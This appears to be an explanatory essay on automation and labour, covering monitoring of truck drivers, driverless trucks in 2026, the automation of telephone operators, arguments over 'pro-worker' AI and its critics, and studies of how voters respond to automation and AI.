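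A review in the online law journal Jotwell retells one case from the book. For 90 minutes, managers repeatedly messaged a sleeping driver, who still had legal driving hours left, to ask why the truck was not moving. When the driver replied that there was a bad storm, a manager answered that the Weather Channel showed only a small rain shower in the area.

As in the skylight problem, somebody far away was interpreting data without seeing the conditions. But a carmaker that misreads its camera images bears the loss itself when it throws away good parts, so it has a reason to listen to workers on the factory floor, while a trucking company that misreads the weather puts much of the risk on the driver.

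Levy found no evidence that the devices made roads safer, and reports that crashes and deaths increased after the devices became compulsory. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the devices caused the increase, but Levy offers plausible reasons why they might have: drivers with a strict time limit hurry, and experienced drivers, who are the safest, are the most likely to quit over monitoring.

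Companies used technology to control drivers before using it to replace them, partly because the technology for control was ready. Most self-driving systems of the time still needed a person in the cab who could take over at short notice. People are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, so companies used more AI to monitor drivers, with cameras that detect drooping eyelids and alarms that wake the driver. Levy therefore calls automation and surveillance complements.

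Pay also encourages drivers to work when tired, because trucking companies typically pay by the mile and pay nothing for hours spent waiting to load. Paying for all working time would reduce the problem at its source, but it would cost companies money, whereas a fatigue camera leaves the pay system unchanged. The government also shaped the employers' choice, because it required the device and exempts truckers from the federal law that gives most workers overtime pay.

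### Driverless trucks in 2026

Levy wrote in 2022 that autonomous trucks were "nowhere near ready" to replace drivers, but that is no longer true on some routes. Autonomous trucks from the American company Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the freight company Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Aurora's second generation of trucks, launched in July, can run without a human observer on board (CFi.CN, *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用*, 2026). At the time, the truck makers Paccar and Volvo had not approved driving without observers.

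Those 440,000 miles are only about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. But production is growing quickly. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. Popa (2026) notes in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, the truckers' union, had sued to overturn the rules only days earlier.

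Levy was right about the order of events, since monitoring spread through the industry years before any truck drove without a person in it. But automation and surveillance complement each other only while someone is in the cab. If observers disappear from most routes, monitoring drivers will have been a step toward replacing them.

### Why Bell kept its telephone operators

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch that could replace operators in 1891, and some independent companies soon installed it. Bell, the dominant company, continued to hire young women to connect calls by hand. In *When Women Were Switches* (1994), Lipartito attributes the delay to a system that Bell's managers had built around these women, whose labour was cheap and whose personal service the managers valued. Bell began using automatic exchanges on a large scale only around 1919, after wages had risen and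 operators had become harder to recruit and more willing to strike.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares American cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times between 1920 and 1940. Automation eliminated most operators' jobs, which had been among the most common jobs for young women. Later generations of young women were still about as likely to work, because office and service jobs grew. But ten years after automation, the existing operators were more likely to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

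Robots in Germany had the opposite effect, because firms kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people. Total employment held up in both cases, but different people lost out, probably in part because of employers' decisions about whom to keep.

### How much choice competition leaves

Competition may force companies to automate regardless of what their managers prefer. If a machine does a task more cheaply than people, a company that keeps using people will lose customers to competitors that automate, so its managers can decide little more than when to switch.

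Trucking lends this objection some support. Around 1980, the US government stopped setting freight rates and opened the industry to new companies, which then competed by cutting pay and conditions. Levy puts a driver's annual pay at $110,000 in 1980 and $47,000 in 2022, presumably after adjusting for inflation, in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022). A company that wanted to pay drivers for their waiting time would have struggled to match its rivals' prices.

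Among car-parts suppliers, however, strong competition held automation back. Helper and colleagues report that American carmakers pushed prices so low that many suppliers could not keep technical staff, and about a quarter of the small ones had no engineers. Of roughly 20 second-tier suppliers that researchers visited for the 2011 survey, only one had robots. One integrator installed automated equipment at a supplier that paid workers $8 an hour and had no maintenance department, and the equipment quickly broke.

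Competition is also slow to push employers towards the cheapest method when they are unsure which method that is or when it takes years to pay off. American manufacturers kept programming and operating apart for decades, although combining them was associated with higher productivity. In McElheran's data, companies that waited to adopt AI avoided an early loss, but the adopters that survived later grew faster. Employers have the most freedom to choose how to organise work during such a period, or when two ways of doing so cost about the same. Trucking companies may soon have less choice, because driverless trucks don't have to stop for a driver to sleep. If these trucks prove reliable and cheap, a company that prefers human drivers will find it hard to keep them on routes where its competitors use driverless trucks.

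## Politics: steering the technology and winning voters

Competition limits what one trucking company can do for its drivers, but a government can set the same rule for every company. If the law required companies to pay drivers for time spent waiting to load, a company that did so would not lose customers to a rival that didn't. On the political view of automation, rules like this determine who bears the cost.

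If a machine saves a company and its customers $1 million a year, and the workers it displaces earn a combined $400,000 a year less in their next jobs, the country is better off, but without public policy the displaced workers bear the whole loss. Unemployment benefits shift part of it to taxpayers, and compulsory severance pay shifts part to the company. Laws against dismissal can shift it to young people looking for a first job, which may have happened with robots in Germany. A government can also act earlier, by influencing which machines companies develop and buy.

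### Innovation policy as social policy

IEP's Breznitz and Zehavi favour acting early. Farrow reports that they advocate "distribution-sensitive innovation policies", which use support for innovation to reduce social disadvantage. Their model is Israel in the 1990s, where public programs gave Soviet immigrants incentives to join the high-tech industry.

The example has limits because the immigrants were highly educated, so a growing industry could use what they already knew. A machine operator who loses a job to a robot at 50 is in a different position. Helping the immigrants into a successful industry also did not spread its gains across the country. Israel became much less equal during its boom, which Breznitz compares to what happened in San Francisco and New York.

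### What makes AI "pro-worker"

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to AI. The three MIT economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five categories, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
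|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | About the same | Unclear |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Oximeter that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Unclear |

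Augmenting workers with better tools does not guarantee them higher pay, because the price of what they produce may fall. Suppose an electric stripper lets electricians install twice as much cable in a day. A day's work then brings in 40% more money if the price per metre falls by 30%, but 20% less if it falls by 60%.

Pay also depends on how scarce a skill is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but American crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because controllers need years of training. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how technology can affect the scarcity of skills. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also lets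 beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet, so no existing worker loses out.

This is why Acemoglu and colleagues call only technology that creates new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker". Such technology produces the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu's earlier model, and the new tasks require expertise that is still scarce. They estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

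But "unambiguously" applies only to workers as a group. After 1980, automation in the US mostly displaced people from factory and office jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations. Most of the displaced workers had no college degree and could not easily move into those occupations. New jobs can also be easy to learn and therefore badly paid, as at Amazon's warehouses.

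### Why companies might choose the wrong technology

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not want pro-worker AI even if it makes workers more productive. One is that managers can gain by making workers easier to replace, even if productivity falls. Suppose a firm earns $100 million, of which workers receive $70 million and owners $30 million. A system that replaces the workers' scarce skills reduces earnings to $95 million and pay to $55 million. The firm produces less, but the owners now receive $40 million. David Noble gave a similar explanation for the rejection of record playback in machine tools.

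Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many AI researchers also see the field's highest goal as building machines that exceed all human abilities, and this draws effort away from tools that depend on a skilled user.

The evidence that the market undersupplies pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their assessment informal and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist. Companies may find automation more profitable simply because it works better. The argument for collaboration also relies partly on AI being too unreliable to work alone, a reason that weakens as agents complete longer projects without help.

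Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policy directions. A simple one is to tax companies equally at the margin for hiring people and for buying software that automates work. The US tax code now taxes hiring much more heavily.

They would also use the government's power as a buyer. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, could for example pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Public money has spread a technology quickly before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But that doesn't show that officials can pick a technology that benefits workers.

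A related proposal is to loosen professional licensing so that nurses with better tools can do some of the work now reserved for doctors. Doctors would face more competition, so even a pro-worker policy can leave some workers worse off.

The general aim has wide support among economists. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter asking leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter does not specify policies.

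### The case for displacing labour

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the aim itself. Its August 2026 reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, argues that living standards rise largely because people find ways to do old tasks with less labour. If a country needs fewer electricians to install the same amount of cable, the rest can do other work and total output grows. ITIF suggests that, under the pro-worker standard, farmers should have received a better hand-planting tool instead of the tractor.

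ITIF adds that many of the jobs machines could take are unpleasant, and that a country that suppresses automation will lose investment to other countries. It favours funding retraining over steering the technology. It cites US government figures as evidence that displaced workers recover. About 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before.

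These figures are less reassuring than ITIF suggests. About a third of the displaced workers had no job, although some had probably retired, and the pay comparison leaves out anyone who could find only part-time work. The figures also cover all kinds of job loss, so they are weak evidence about people whose skills a machine has made obsolete. The telephone operators whom Feigenbaum and Gross studied were still worse off ten years after automation.

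The best reply to ITIF is that automation can make a country richer while ruining the people it displaces. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with automation and that it can lower prices and raise wages, but they worry that the losses are concentrated. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and wages in general recovered only when railways, offices and new industries created skilled work. ITIF's argument also depends on such work existing, since displaced electricians can add to output only if someone wants the work they can do.

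ITIF has a stronger case in doubting that governments can steer technology well. Officials would have to know in advance which tools will create new tasks, and even Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure about tools already in use. They tentatively classify an AI search tool for patent examiners as pro-worker, but only if examiners use it to make deeper comparisons and not just to work faster. Breznitz also warns that nobody can predict the full social effects of an innovation policy. Equal taxation is easier to defend because it does not require officials to judge individual technologies. ITIF opposes it as well, but removing a tax advantage for software does not amount to suppressing it.

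### Whom voters blame

Governments are unlikely to adopt these policies unless voters want them. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

In *Misattributed blame?* (2022), the IEP scholar Nicole Wu used the same survey to test whether workers threatened by automation blame foreigners instead. She matched respondents' descriptions of their jobs to Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation risk, then compared the attitudes of about 1,800 workers, controlling for education, income, party, nationalism and other characteristics. Compared with workers in jobs with no risk, those in jobs with the maximum risk had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration, and 1.4 times the odds of giving a more hostile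 one on free trade agreements. Automation risk had no clear relationship with attitudes to offshoring, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

Workers at risk from automation might also be at risk from imports, which would give them good reason to oppose trade. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for about 1,100 people in jobs that foreign competition barely affects, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found similar results. The finding on trade is more convincing than the one on immigration, since a restaurant server can compete with immigrants for work but not with imports. Still, the study only compares people at one point in time, and its measure of risk comes from the disputed labels behind Frey and Osborne's forecast.

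*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) reports an experiment that separates the effect of automation from other differences between workers. Some Americans received direct cues about technology displacing workers. Among them, Republicans became more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration and Democrats became more likely to support higher tariffs, but both remained reluctant to restrict technology.

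Better information did not correct this in three experiments by Zhang (2022), reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*. Raising awareness of workplace automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for policies that prepare workers for automation, according to *No rage against machines* (2019), a summary of an early version of the paper by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) note in *Rage Against the Machine?* that the information changed Zhang's respondents' beliefs about the risks of automation but not their policy preferences.

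Wu found that cues about automation changed some policy preferences, while Zhang found that they did not. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Zhang tested whether people would become less hostile to globalisation, and Wu found that some became more hostile. Wu's effects also depended on party, so an average over all voters would partly hide them. In both studies, learning about automation did not make people want policies that deal with it.

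One likely reason is that people don't expect machines to take their own jobs. In a 2016 survey that Wu cites, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths of that group thought their own jobs would still exist. Another likely reason is that automation may not seem unfair. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) offers this as part of the explanation for a similar result in a US experiment.

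### Whether welfare spending calmed voters

People might be less inclined to vote for populists if governments compensate them for their losses. The IEP fellow Jane Gingrich tested this in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) by comparing countries' early retirement benefits, public services and labour regulation with the party choices of different groups of workers. She used 20 waves of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks similar questions in many countries.

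Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left, and also for right-wing populists. Compensation made little difference. Where spending and regulation did matter, they increased both kinds of voting among these workers.

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* summarises Gingrich's explanation, which is that automation reduces people's income, drawing them to the left, and their status, drawing them to the populist right. Benefits replace some of the income but not the status of a skilled job. Gingrich therefore thinks governments need to create new economic winners as well as compensate losers, which is similar to the argument for pro-worker AI. However, the study concerns votes, and benefits that fail to win back displaced workers' votes may still help them pay the rent. Countries with generous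 benefits also differ from others in many ways that could affect elections.

### Attitudes since ChatGPT

Wu's and Zhang's studies used data from before ChatGPT, when automation mostly meant robots and self-driving vehicles. Gingrich has since tested how people react to using generative AI themselves, in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, which CIFAR partly funded. In July 2023, the researchers asked 1,041 working-age adults in the UK to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

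Using ChatGPT did not make people more worried about their own jobs. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left. Men accounted for the whole increase in support for training, about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

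Haslberger and colleagues predicted that people would fear for their jobs and therefore want more protection. When this fear did not appear, they suggested that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not register it before the experiment, so it needs a separate test. All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, and using a 2023 chatbot for half an hour is very different from working with AI every day. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42% of American workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not.

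A much larger experiment suggests that many people now want government action. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

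| Statement | Content | Change in share wanting intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | New jobs and higher productivity; support the technology | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | Uncertain effects; support the technology and protect workers | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and worse conditions; protect workers | +6.7 points |

All three statements also slightly increased support for redistribution, and may have done the same for education and regulation. This differs from Zhang's result, probably in part because Battiston and colleagues' statements promised policies as well as describing a threat. People may not ask for a remedy until a politician connects it to the problem.

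Getting people to act is harder. About 45% of those who had read no statement were willing to sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. The statements also tended to move people away from their earlier views, which reduced polarisation. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties had said so little about AI, since an issue that neither divides nor mobilises voters is of little use in a campaign.

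One older finding, that voters hardly think about automation or want anything done about it, no longer holds. Wu's finding about blame may still hold, because neither of the newer experiments included policy questions about immigration limits or tariffs. Voters who want the government to act on AI could still prefer a tariff to a training program.

In contrast to the earlier research on populism, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections and found that AI adoption increased the Democrats' share of the vote, partly because local economies improved. Their measure of adoption is based on how tight the local labour market for AI is, so it is probably better at identifying places where AI brought jobs than places where it removed them.
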